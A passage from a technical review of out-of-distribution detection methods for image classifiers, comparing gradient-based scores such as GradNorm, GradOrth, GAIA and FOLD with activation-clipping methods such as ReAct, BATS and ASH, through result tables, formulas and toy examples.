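| MNIST | SVHN | 99.0 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.8 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.8 | 99.5 | 91.9 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 81.1 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| Average | | 93.5 | 90.6 | 92.5 |

The output term alone had the highest average of all the scores. Multiplying it by the feature norm, which gives GradNorm, lowered AUROC on five of the six pairings. On the sixth, CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it raised AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. ExGrad did best on house numbers against digits. With only one network per training set, a one-point gap between averages means little, but GradNorm's five losses are fairly consistent.

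One of the seven gradient scores shows why such tables need care. It weights the gradient for each label by the network's own probability, adds the gradients up and takes the squared L2 norm of the total. That total is exactly zero for every image:

Σₖ pₖ ∇ log pₖ = Σₖ ∇pₖ = ∇(Σₖ pₖ) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. The score still reached an average AUROC of 74.1% with the last layer's gradient and 72.5% with the whole network's. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic are the likely source, and their size apparently varies between familiar and unfamiliar images.

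### ImageNet

For the larger test, Igoe and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' code, with the same ResNetv2-101 and four OOD sets. They evaluated four output scores, each alone and multiplied by ‖h‖₁. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

| Output score | Alone | Times ‖h‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Total variation | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
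| Sum of squared probabilities | 79.9 | 74.8 |

On ImageNet, adding the feature norm improves detection for three of the four output scores, by up to five points. Igoe and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more often overconfident, which would make their predictions alone less reliable on ImageNet than on handwritten digits.

Feature norm times energy scored higher than GradNorm on all four OOD sets, with the largest gap on Places (87.2% against 84.9%) and the smallest on Textures (81.7% against 81.1%). The two scores don't use quite the same information, because energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which the total variation distance discards. But computing the logits doesn't require a gradient, so the result still supports the main claim that a simple product can do better than GradNorm.

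ExGrad, which did better than GradNorm on the small sets, fell to 69.4% on ImageNet, below every output score used alone. This weakens any general claim that gradients are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The conflict between ExGrad's two factors probably explains part of the drop, since the feature norm matters more on ImageNet, but it can't explain all of it. The sum of squared probabilities equals one minus ExGrad's output term, so it should agree with the feature norm, yet multiplying it by that norm lowered AUROC from 79.9% to 74.8%. Igoe and colleagues guess that this has to do with the number of classes, but don't explain it further.

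They then varied the norm applied to h, from L0 (the number of non-zero features) to L∞. Combining 12 norms with the four output scores gave 48 detectors. The best, the L0.3 norm times energy, had an average AUROC of 91.7%, compared with 90.1% for MOS, Huang and Li's detector, which requires extra training. Norms with a low exponent give more weight to how many features are active and less to a few very large ones.

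Igoe and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they picked the best of 48 combinations using the test images themselves. The 91.7% is therefore probably too high for new data. The 87.9% for the L1 norm does not depend on this selection.

### Does an unfamiliar image require new features?

Igoe and colleagues also tested the feature-extraction hypothesis more directly. They point out that GradNorm's loss concerns only one image. The network can reduce this loss just by making its prediction for that image more even, without learning any new features, and the loss doesn't constrain its predictions for other images.

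They therefore built a score called BatchGrad, whose loss also includes one training image from each class. A network can only do well on this loss if it still labels the known classes correctly. As in ExGrad, the score averages the L1 norm over the possible labels of the test image, weighted by their probabilities. If large gradients reflect missing features, the gradient of the whole network should work better than that of the last layer, because the earlier layers extract the features. AUROC is again in percent:

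| Training set | OOD set | Last layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.1 | 50.2 |
| Average | | 92.5 | 78.7 |

On average, the last-layer gradient did much better than the whole-network gradient, and Igoe and colleagues reject the hypothesis partly for this reason. But the difference comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 network, where the whole-network gradient did no better than chance. On the other four pairings, both gradients averaged about 93%.

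A weakness of the design is that the training images only add a term that does not depend on the test image, because the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients. This term does not measure how hard it would be to learn the new image while keeping the known classes, and if it is large, it can obscure the test image's own gradient. That may be what happened with CIFAR-10. More generally, a gradient measures how steeply the loss changes at the current weights, and a steep slope does not necessarily mean that the weights must move far.

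BatchGrad is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. Comparing layers gives better evidence because it covers many scores. In Huang and colleagues' tests, gradients from the last layer did much better than gradients from the whole network. In Igoe and colleagues' small tests, using the whole network lowered GradNorm's AUROC from 90.6% to 89.2% and left ExGrad's almost unchanged, at 92.6% against 92.5%. The largest gain for any of their seven scores was 1.1 points.

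### What deeper gradients could still add

The product formula applies only to the final layer. In an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient for one image is still an outer product, but its two vectors are the activations that enter that layer and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. These derivatives depend on the weights of all later layers and on which ReLUs are active. In general, neither vector can be computed from h and the probabilities, because two images can have the same penultimate features but different activations in earlier layers.

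In a convolutional layer, the same weights apply at every position in the image, so the gradient is the sum of one such table for each position. Its norm is no longer the product of a factor for the activations and a factor for the derivatives.

Deeper gradients can therefore contain information that the penultimate features and outputs lack. The tests above show only that summing the gradients' absolute or squared entries, which discards their direction, does not use this information well. A good result with deeper gradients would not by itself show that the gradients were necessary. The same layers' activations might have worked just as well, so a fair test would compare the two.

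Later methods use the gradient's direction, its behaviour at inner layers, or second derivatives. Seleznova and colleagues, for example, base GradPCA on the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their gradients. In trained networks, the kernel tends to form blocks of inputs from the same class, so the average gradient of each class summarizes that class well. For the last layer, the similarity is (g · g′)(h · h′), where g′ and h′ belong to the second input, so it again requires only features and outputs. Any further information would have to come from the earlier layers.

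### GradOrth: projecting the gradient

GradOrth checks whether a gradient points in directions that are common among familiar images. For ImageNet, it works as follows:

1. Run ten training images per class through the network and collect their penultimate features in a matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, and keep the fewest directions that account for 97% of the matrix's sum of squares.
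3. For a new image, compute the last-layer gradient and project it onto these directions, discarding the rest.
4. Take the L2 norm of what is left as the score. A higher score means a more familiar image.

The gradient is the product of g and h, as the appendix to *GradOrth* also derives, and the projection acts only on h. If P is the projection, the score is therefore

S = ‖g‖₂ · ‖Ph‖₂.

This has the same form as GradNorm, with an output factor and a feature factor. It differs in that its feature factor, ‖Ph‖₂, measures only the part of the features in the familiar directions. Computing it requires no gradient.

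With a ResNet-50 on the four ImageNet OOD sets, GradOrth's FPR95 was 11.04%, 19.61%, 33.67% and 11.19%, an average of 18.88% (the paper prints 18.57%). This beat GradNorm, which averaged 40.29%, and the best competing method, a version of the pruning method ASH, which averaged 22.73%. Without the singular value decomposition, GradOrth's average rose to 32.69%, so most of its advantage over GradNorm depends on choosing the right directions in feature space.

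Averaging the projections over all layers gave an FPR95 of 20.35%, so the deeper gradients did not help here either. *GradOrth* does not compare its method with the obvious gradient-free baselines, ‖Ph‖₂ alone and ‖Ph‖₂ times an output score such as energy. Its results therefore support using familiar directions but do not show that gradients help find or measure them.

### GAIA: gradients at inner layers

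*GAIA* (2023) uses attribution gradients, which measure how much a class score changes when one value in an inner layer changes. Visualisation tools use them to highlight the parts of an image that led to a label. For unfamiliar images, the highlighted areas are often scattered and meaningless, and GAIA is designed to detect this disorder.

The method has two versions, and in both a higher score means a less familiar image. GAIA-Z computes derivatives of the predicted class's logit in the chosen layers and finds the share of nonzero derivatives in each channel. Unfamiliar images have far fewer zeros. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared shares across channels.

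GAIA-A differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities of all the classes with respect to inner activations. GradNorm's loss is the same sum apart from a constant and a negative factor, but GradNorm differentiates it with respect to weights. For each channel, GAIA-A averages the derivatives over the image and takes the absolute value. It then divides by the square root of a similar average at the last feature map, because this average tends to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images in the opposite direction. It combines the channels as GAIA-Z does.

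The table gives average FPR95 in percent. The best other method is ASH for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k and ReAct for CIFAR-100.

| Training set and network | GradNorm | Best other method | GAIA-A | GAIA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 64.31 | 26.36 | 12.73 | 3.26 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 86.32 | 74.51 | 68.97 | 29.10 |
| ImageNet-1k, ResNetv2-101 | 54.70 | 32.18 | 37.42 | 52.92 |

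On the CIFAR sets, GAIA-Z is far ahead. GradNorm does much worse there than in Huang and colleagues' CIFAR tests, which used a different network and partly different OOD sets. On ImageNet, GAIA-A beats GradNorm by 17 points but loses to ASH, which uses no gradient. GAIA-Z does well on ImageNet only when the OOD set is Textures, with an FPR95 of 11.32%.

GAIA is the best evidence so far that inner layers contain information the last layer lacks. On CIFAR-100, using the network's last two blocks of layers instead of only the last block lowered GAIA-Z's FPR95 from 49.97% to 27.86%. But on ImageNet, adding the earlier blocks made both versions of GAIA worse.

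It's less clear that the gradient itself matters. In a ReLU network, a derivative of exactly zero usually means that inactive units block every path from that value to the class score. GAIA-Z therefore probably measures, in large part, how many units in the later layers are active. Counting them directly would take only a forward pass. The main comparisons in *GAIA* include neither this count nor any other score that uses the same layers' activations in the same way.

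Like GradNorm, GAIA-A gets much of its benefit from combining two signals. On ImageNet, the inner derivatives alone gave an FPR95 of 56.72%, slightly worse than GradNorm, and the derivatives at the last feature map alone gave 67.02%. Together they gave 37.42%. In a network that computes h by averaging the last feature map, the derivatives at that map depend only on W and the probabilities, so this second signal requires no backward pass.

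*GAIA* lists batch processing as an advantage over GradNorm, which it says must compute weight gradients one image at a time. This is true of the original procedure, but the product formula works on any number of images at once. GAIA does worse on vision transformers, for which attribution methods are less well developed.

### FOLD: curvature without a backward pass

In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. They used the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the diagonal entries in the matrix of a loss's second derivatives. In an ImageNet-1k network, the trace with respect to all the weights was about 26,800 for familiar images, 46,500 for near-OOD images and 61,300 for far-OOD images.

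Estimating this for every new image would be slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature of the energy function with respect to the penultimate features. This has a simple formula. With respect to the logits, the trace of the Hessian is

Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ),

which is the output term of ExGrad. Carrying it back to the features brings in the classifier's weights. If wₖ is the row of W for class k, the trace becomes

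Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖwₖ‖².

This trace is the spread of the classes' weight rows around their average, with each class weighted by its probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and large when the probability is split between classes with very different weights. In the toy network from earlier, the rows were (2, 1) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, 1) for truck. An even split between dog and truck gives a trace of 0.25, and an even split between cat and truck gives 2.25, although MSP is 50% in both cases.

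Before computing the probabilities, FOLD also divides h by its length raised to a power α between 0 and 1. This limits the effect of very large features, which would otherwise make the prediction almost certain and the curvature almost zero. Park and colleagues found that α near 1 suits CIFAR-10 and α near 0.2 suits ImageNet, where the size of the features is more informative.

FOLD averaged 87.20% AUROC across four training sets in the OpenOOD benchmark, compared with 86.28% for ReAct and 86.23% for a method that measures the distance to the nearest training features. On ImageNet-1k alone, FOLD reached 85.74%, above energy (84.03%) but below ReAct (87.15%) and ASH (88.71%). Park and colleagues did not include GradNorm in these comparisons.

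FOLD needs only h, W and the probabilities at test time, not a gradient or a Hessian, so it supports Igoe and colleagues' view more than it challenges it, even though the idea came from studying curvature. Using the weight rows seems to help. On ImageNet-1k, the trace with respect to the features, which uses them, had an AUROC of 85.74%, compared with 84.10% for the trace with respect to the logits. On CIFAR-10 there was almost no difference.

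Unlike *GradOrth* and *GAIA*, the paper includes a fairly close comparison with a simpler baseline. Park and colleagues applied the same division of the features h to other detectors. On CIFAR-10, this rescaling raised MSP's AUROC from 89.83% to 92.01%, compared with 92.46% for FOLD. Rescaled MSP also had a lower FPR95 than FOLD (27.84% against 29.43%). On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, rescaled MSP reached an AUROC of 88.31% and FOLD 88.65%. Most of FOLD's advantage over MSP in these tests therefore comes from rescaling the features, and the curvature formula adds less than half a point of AUROC.

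The choice of α also matters. Park and colleagues chose it using a separate set of OOD images, which users often don't have. Their alternative, AutoFOLD, creates artificial unfamiliar examples by removing the correct class's logit from the classifier's output for familiar images. AutoFOLD's average AUROC was 86.24%, about the same as that of ReAct and the nearest-neighbour method.

Park and colleagues also prove that expected curvature is higher for OOD inputs in a simplified two-class model. The proof assumes that the average logit of OOD inputs is no farther from zero than that of familiar inputs, so that the classifier is no more confident about OOD inputs. Confidence-based detectors such as MSP already rely on much the same assumption, and overconfident networks violate it.

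## Why does cutting off high activations expose unfamiliar inputs?

ReAct clips only the largest activations, whereas FOLD shrinks all of them in the same proportion by dividing the feature vector by a power of its length. Sun and colleagues noticed that OOD images push some penultimate units far above their usual level. A few such units can raise the logits, and therefore the energy score, enough to make an OOD image look more familiar than an image from a known class.

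### The algorithm

ReAct needs some familiar images to set its limit, and then adds one operation to each forward pass:

1. Run in-distribution images through the network and collect their penultimate activations.
2. Choose a percentile p and set the limit c so that p% of those activations lie below it. All units share the same limit.
3. For a new image, compute h as usual and replace every activation hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c).
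4. Compute the logits from the clipped vector h̄, as f = Wh̄ + b.
5. Take the energy score of these logits and compare it with the threshold γ.

Sun and colleagues used p = 90, so one in ten familiar activations also exceeds the limit, which is c = 1.00 for their ResNet-50. The threshold γ therefore has to be set from the clipped scores of familiar images, which are lower than the unclipped ones. As c grows, the clipped score approaches the ordinary energy score.

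### The pattern in the activations

Sun and colleagues averaged the activation of each of the 2,048 units in the ResNet-50's penultimate layer, first over ImageNet images and then over the plant photographs of iNaturalist. The averages were almost the same across units on ImageNet but varied widely on iNaturalist, where some units averaged far above the rest. The unit averages had a long right tail (positive skew) on all four OOD datasets in the ImageNet suite, and images of random noise produced a similar pattern.

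Averaging over whole image sets may exaggerate the contrast. A photograph of a dog presumably also activates some units strongly, but averaging over 1,000 classes evens out such peaks. The iNaturalist set contains only plants, and images of plants probably activate many of the same units as one another. Unit averages for a single ImageNet class would be a closer comparison to the iNaturalist averages.

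*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a finding from AdaSCALE, a later rescaling method, that slightly perturbing an input shifts its high activations far more when the input is OOD than when it is familiar. High activations therefore seem to be less stable for unfamiliar inputs, whatever their average height.

### An example with eight units

Suppose a network has eight penultimate units and two classes. The predicted class has a weight of 1 on every unit, and the other class always has a logit of 0. A familiar input activates all eight units at 0.6. An unfamiliar input activates one unit at 4.5 and the other seven at 0.1.

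| | Familiar input | Novel input |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Energy score | 4.81 | 5.21 |
| GradNorm | 4.72 | 5.14 |
| Sum after clipping at 1 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Energy score after clipping | 4.81 | 1.87 |
| GradNorm after clipping | 4.72 | 1.17 |

Before clipping, the energy score incorrectly ranks the novel input as more familiar than the familiar one. GradNorm does too, because its feature factor U is the sum of the activations, which is 4.8 for the familiar input and 5.2 for the novel one, and both predictions are nearly certain. Clipping activations at 1 doesn't change the familiar input's sum but lowers the novel input's by 3.5, which corrects both rankings.

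Clipping works in this example because one unit supplies most of the novel input's total. If the same total of 5.2 came from eight activations of 0.65, clipping at 1 would change nothing. Familiar inputs can have peaks too. For example, one activation of 3 and seven of 0.4 add up to 5.8, which clipping reduces to 3.8. ReAct therefore depends on high peaks being more common, or higher, in unfamiliar images than in familiar ones.

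### The results from 2021

Sun and colleagues tested ReAct on the ImageNet suite with a ResNet-50 and with MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones. The table gives the FPR95 for each set and the averages, in percent. Of the methods they compared with ReAct, ODIN had the lowest average FPR95. The comparison did not include GradNorm.

| Network | Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
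|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| ResNet-50 | ODIN | 47.66 | 60.15 | 67.89 | 50.23 | 56.48 | 85.41 |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 | 92.95 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Energy | 59.50 | 62.65 | 69.37 | 58.05 | 62.39 | 84.91 |
| MobileNet-v2 | ODIN | 55.39 | 54.07 | 57.36 | 49.96 | 54.20 | 85.81 |
| MobileNet-v2 | ReAct | 42.40 | 47.69 | 51.56 | 38.42 | 45.02 | 89.47 |

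On the ResNet-50, clipping nearly halved the energy score's average error but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. It helped much less on Textures (6 points) than on the other three sets (31 to 35 points). On MobileNet, clipping helped most on Textures. The benefit thus depends on the combination of network and test set, so the ResNet-50's weaker result on surface patterns than on scenes and plants doesn't generalize to all networks.

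Clipping changes the logits, so it also works with other scores. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and averaged over six OOD sets. These are the average FPR95 figures without and with clipping:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.71 → 53.81 | 80.72 → 75.45 | 66.95 → 58.28 |
| ODIN | 31.10 → 28.81 | 66.21 → 59.91 | 56.48 → 44.10 |
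| Energy | 35.60 → 32.91 | 71.93 → 59.61 | 58.41 → 31.43 |

All nine averages improved, but those on CIFAR-10 improved by only two or three points, and ODIN without clipping still did better there than energy with clipping. An average can also improve while the result on one dataset gets worse. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, repeated the comparison with their own ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Clipping lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 37.01% to 33.84% on average, but raised it from 15.18% to 22.80% on images from Tiny ImageNet.

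Sun and colleagues also tried clipping at the output of each of the ResNet-50's four blocks of layers. Clipping after the first block gave an average FPR95 of 84.83%, after the second 76.25% and after the third 63.87%, all worse than the 58.41% without clipping. Only clipping after the fourth block, which feeds the final layer, improved the average, lowering it to 31.43%. The researchers suggest that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which familiar and unfamiliar images share.

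Clipping early blocks need not do so much damage. Zhu and colleagues developed BATS, a variant of ReAct that gives every channel its own upper and lower limits. *TSRE* (2025) classes it as a typical-set method, in contrast to ReAct's single threshold. With loose limits in the early blocks, BATS gave an average FPR95 between 53.84% and 59.08% when applied to one of the first three blocks, compared with 58.16% for no clipping. Applying it to the fourth block gave 27.11%, and applying it to all four gave 26.12%, so clipping the early blocks helped little even when it did no harm.

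### GradNorm with clipped features

In the eight-unit example, clipping repaired both GradNorm and the energy score. To combine clipping with GradNorm on a real network, one clips h, recomputes the class probabilities and multiplies the two GradNorm factors as before. Zhu and colleagues tested this combination, as did Park, Jung and Teoh (2023) in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The table gives average FPR95 on the four ImageNet OOD sets, without and with clipping.

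| Test | Network | GradNorm | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 40.08 → 26.84 | 58.16 → 32.22 |
| Zhu and colleagues | MobileNet-v2 | 41.84 → 34.15 | 60.00 → 46.70 |
| Park, Jung and Teoh | ResNet-50 | 27.22 → 25.13 | 39.62 → 32.69 |

Clipped GradNorm did better than clipped energy in all three rows, and on MobileNet even unclipped GradNorm did better than clipped energy. How much clipping helps GradNorm is much less certain, since it lowered FPR95 by 13 points on one ResNet-50 and by 2 on the other. The two networks have different weights, and Zhu and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with a smoothed version. Both GradNorm and energy started from a much lower error on the network that Park, Jung and Teoh used, so clipping had less error to remove.

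The smaller gain also varied by dataset. Clipping lowered GradNorm's FPR95 on Textures from 28.69% to 23.60%, but raised it slightly on iNaturalist, from 13.70% to 14.88%. It also raised it from 35.75% to 39.46% on OpenImage-O, a fifth set that Park, Jung and Teoh included. The average FPR95 over all five sets fell by less than one percentage point.

Combining the L1 norm with clipping could help on ImageNet because the norm counts every activation in full, so one very large unit can dominate it. Igoe and colleagues got their best ImageNet result with a norm of exponent 0.3, which gives such a unit much less weight. Clipping also limits the unit's influence, but more abruptly.

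### How much clipping should remove

Sun and colleagues supported ReAct with a calculation of how much clipping lowers an average activation. It begins with familiar inputs. They model each activation as a rectified Gaussian: draw a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replace it with zero if it is negative. Clipping at a limit c above μ affects only the upper tail. The expected reduction is the average amount by which an activation exceeds c, counting zero when it does not:

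R_in = σ·φ(a) − (c − μ)·[1 − Φ(a)], where a = (c − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability.

For unfamiliar inputs they imagine two stages. Each OOD set gives every unit its own typical level, and individual activations then vary around that level. Since the typical levels have a long right tail, the mixture has one too. Sun and colleagues model it with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution, which joins two half-bells of different widths at μ. The lower half has width (1 + ε)σ and the upper half (1 − ε)σ, so a negative ε stretches the upper tail. The expected reduction becomes

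R_out = (1 − ε)·{s·φ(a′) − (c − μ)·[1 − Φ(a′)]}, where s = (1 − ε)σ and a′ = (c − μ)/s.

With ε = 0 and the same σ, this is the formula for familiar inputs. Sun and colleagues plot the reduction for μ = 0.5 and c = 1. At those values the formulas give:

| Activations | σ | ε | Mean before clipping | Reduction | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
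| Skewed | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| More variable | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Skewed and more variable | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.18 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Skew alone makes the reduction about three times as large, and skew together with greater variability makes it more than eleven times as large. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because a cut at c must remove more from a distribution that has more of its weight far above c. Sun and colleagues observed the positive skew in real networks but did not derive it. They also assume that activations follow these particular curves and that one curve describes all the units.

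The table shows that in this model, unfamiliar inputs have a higher average activation than familiar ones before clipping, and one at least as high after it. If higher activations mean higher logits, as the next step of the theory requires, the energy score should rank most unfamiliar images above familiar ones. But the real ResNet-50's unclipped energy score ranks a familiar image above an unfamiliar one 86% of the time. The mismatch arises because the model gives both kinds of input the same μ. The calculation can explain why clipping reduces the activations of unfamiliar inputs more, but it does not reproduce the scores.

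Clipping high activations may be justified even if OOD activations aren't skewed. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the best feature transformation for a given distribution of OOD activations. Under strong regularisation, the transformation flattened large values for every distribution the paper tried, much as ReAct does. The paper suggests that ReAct may correspond to assuming that OOD features are Gaussian, whereas Sun and colleagues assumed a skewed distribution.

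### From activations to logits

Suppose that clipping lowers each activation by δ more, on average, for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The logit of class k then falls by an extra

δ · Σᵢ Wₖᵢ.

The extra clipping lowers the logit of class k only if the weights of that class have a positive sum. If the sum is negative, the clipping raises the logit. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that the sum is positive for every class. They call this assumption harmless because adding the same positive constant to all the weights does not change any class probability.

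Adding a constant t to every final-layer weight adds t·Σᵢhᵢ to every logit. This doesn't change MSP, which uses only the probabilities, but it raises the energy score by the same amount. For a ReLU network, Σᵢhᵢ is GradNorm's feature factor U, so the new score is the original energy score plus t·U and can rank images differently.

Sun and colleagues report that adding such a constant and then clipping improves detection, and they take this as support for the theory. But Igoe and colleagues found that multiplying energy by the feature norm helps even without clipping, so the improvement may come from the extra feature term. The main ReAct results use the original weights, so they do not depend on the assumption.

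We can also conclude little about MSP from this argument, because the probabilities stay the same if every logit falls by the same amount. Clipping can help MSP only by changing the differences between logits, which the theory does not cover. This fits the ImageNet results, where clipping lowered FPR95 by 27 points for energy but by only 9 for MSP.

### A larger average reduction is not enough

Clipping can lower the scores of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar inputs on average without improving detection, because AUROC depends on how pairs of inputs rank. The four eight-unit inputs described above show this when scored by the sum of their activations, which ranks them exactly as the energy score does.

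| Input | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, all at 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Familiar, one at 3 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Novel, one at 4.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Novel, all at 0.65 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The familiar inputs lose 1.0 on average and the novel ones 1.75, but AUROC stays at 50%. Clipping corrects the order of the familiar input with even activations and the novel input with peaked activations. It also reverses the order of the peaked familiar input and the even novel one, which was correct before clipping.

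Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the general rule. If no two inputs have equal scores, the change in AUROC is the probability that a random pair changes from wrong to right, minus the probability that it changes from right to wrong. For a very small change in the scores, only pairs that were almost tied can switch. If M is the original difference between the familiar and the unfamiliar score, and D is the rate at which the change widens that difference, then, under some smoothness conditions, AUROC initially changes at the rate

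(density of M at 0) × (average of D among pairs with M = 0).

The average of D over all pairs can have the opposite sign. Sun and colleagues calculated this kind of overall average, so their theory alone could not guarantee that clipping would correct the ranking of more pairs than it spoiled. ReAct's measured AUROC shows that it did on ImageNet.

Wang and Xiao also prove that no fixed change to a score can improve AUROC for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If the change reverses the order of two inputs or makes them tie, it lowers AUROC for some pair of distributions. Their experiments moved features towards known classes instead of clipping them, but the theorem applies to ReAct too.

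### An explanation based on variance

Sun and colleagues' theory focuses on how far the scores of unfamiliar inputs fall, while Zhu and colleagues start from the familiar ones. Because extreme activations are rare in training, Zhu and colleagues expect the final layer to handle them poorly in any image. They argue that these activations spread out the scores of familiar images and make it harder to set a good threshold.

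BATS takes its clipping limits from batch normalisation, a layer that gives each channel a learned mean and standard deviation. It clips each channel at λ standard deviations above and below the mean. If the values are Gaussian, the ResNet-50 setting of λ = 1.25 cuts the variance by about a third. By the same formula as R_in, the upper limit alone lowers the mean by only about 0.05 standard deviations. A much smaller λ would reduce the variance further but distort the features too much.

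BATS had a lower average FPR95 than ReAct on the ResNet-50 (27.11% against 32.22%) and on MobileNet (41.09% against 46.70%). This is evidence for fitting the activation limit to each channel, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from steadier scores for familiar images or lower scores for unfamiliar ones, because BATS changes both.

### Is batch normalisation the cause?

Sun and colleagues also asked why OOD images produce such high activations in the first place, and they suspected batch normalisation. In training, the layer computes the mean m and variance v of each channel from the current batch of images. At test time it uses stored estimates of m and v from the training data. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it computes

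BN(z) = g·(z − m)/√v + β,

where g and β are learned. On familiar images the output averages about β. If a set of OOD images has a channel average three standard deviations above m, the output averages β + 3g instead. The stored statistics do not fit the new images, and some channels come out far too high.

To test this, Sun and colleagues recomputed m and v on a batch of OOD images. The peaks in the unit averages disappeared, and detection improved. The table gives AUROC in percent:

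| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 89.95 | 85.89 | 82.86 | 85.99 | 86.17 |
| ReAct | 96.22 | 94.20 | 91.58 | 89.80 | 92.95 |
| OOD statistics | 99.59 | 99.09 | 98.32 | 91.43 | 97.11 |

The original table appears to have its SUN and Places headings swapped, since its figures for energy and ReAct match the main results only in the order shown here. Sun and colleagues treat the last row as an upper bound for ReAct, because a real detector seldom receives a whole batch of images already known to be OOD. ReAct, which uses one image at a time, closes about three-fifths of the gap between energy and that bound.

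The test is weaker evidence about the cause than it appears from these figures. Batch normalisation with freshly computed statistics gives each channel the same mean and spread for any set of images, so the peaks had to shrink. A batch from a single ImageNet class would probably also have uneven channel averages under the stored statistics, and these would become even once the statistics were re-estimated. The high AUROC also depends on processing the two groups differently, which requires knowing in advance which images are unfamiliar. The experiment shows that mismatched statistics can produce the pattern, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

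The doctoral thesis *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) kept the same explanation and test. Both works also examine networks that use group normalisation or weight normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Group normalisation computes its statistics separately for each image, from groups of channels, and weight normalisation rescales the weights instead of the activations, so neither stores the mean and variance of the training activations. If those stored values were the only cause of the irregular activations, the irregularities should disappear in these networks, and clipping should have little to correct.

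Sun and colleagues found similarly irregular activations in both cases, and clipping helped. Except in the last column, the figures are FPR95:

| Normalisation | Clipping | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | no | 65.38 | 65.11 | 65.46 | 69.17 | 66.28 | 85.38 |
| Group | yes | 39.45 | 51.57 | 52.78 | 62.50 | 51.58 | 87.48 |
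| Weight | no | 40.71 | 48.07 | 50.92 | 61.65 | 50.34 | 87.62 |
| Weight | yes | 19.73 | 31.39 | 42.34 | 13.74 | 26.80 | 93.76 |

Clipping reduced average FPR95 by 23.5 points on a network with weight normalisation, almost as much as the 27 points on the batch-normalised ResNet-50, so batch normalisation cannot be the only source of the peaks. Sun and colleagues suggest that, whatever the type of normalisation, training fits the network to familiar data and leaves its activations poorly controlled on anything else. They report no equivalent of the re-estimation test for the other two types of normalisation.

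The gain with group normalisation was smaller, at 14.7 points, and the results on Textures were mixed. Clipping lowered FPR95 on Textures from 69.17% to 62.50%, meaning the detector accepted fewer unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. But it also lowered AUROC from 83.22% to 81.76%, meaning the detector ranked familiar and unfamiliar images slightly worse overall.

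## Is it better to clip, prune or rescale activations?

ReAct lowers a network's highest activations and leaves the others unchanged. ASH, published the following year, instead sets the lowest activations to zero and, in its strongest versions, enlarges the rest. Both methods detect unfamiliar images much better than the plain energy score. This is puzzling, because if abnormally high activations make unfamiliar images look familiar, enlarging high activations should make detection worse.

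### Three versions of ASH

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from the idea that large networks produce more detailed features than they need. ASH finds the p-th percentile of an image's own activations and sets everything below it to zero. Let Q be the sum of the image's activations before this step (the same quantity as GradNorm's factor U), Qₚ the sum of the activations that survive, and n the number of survivors. The three versions differ in what they do with the survivors:

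| Version | A surviving activation hᵢ becomes |
|---|---|
| ASH-P (prune) | hᵢ |
| ASH-B (binarize) | Q/n |
| ASH-S (scale) | hᵢ · exp(Q/Qₚ) |

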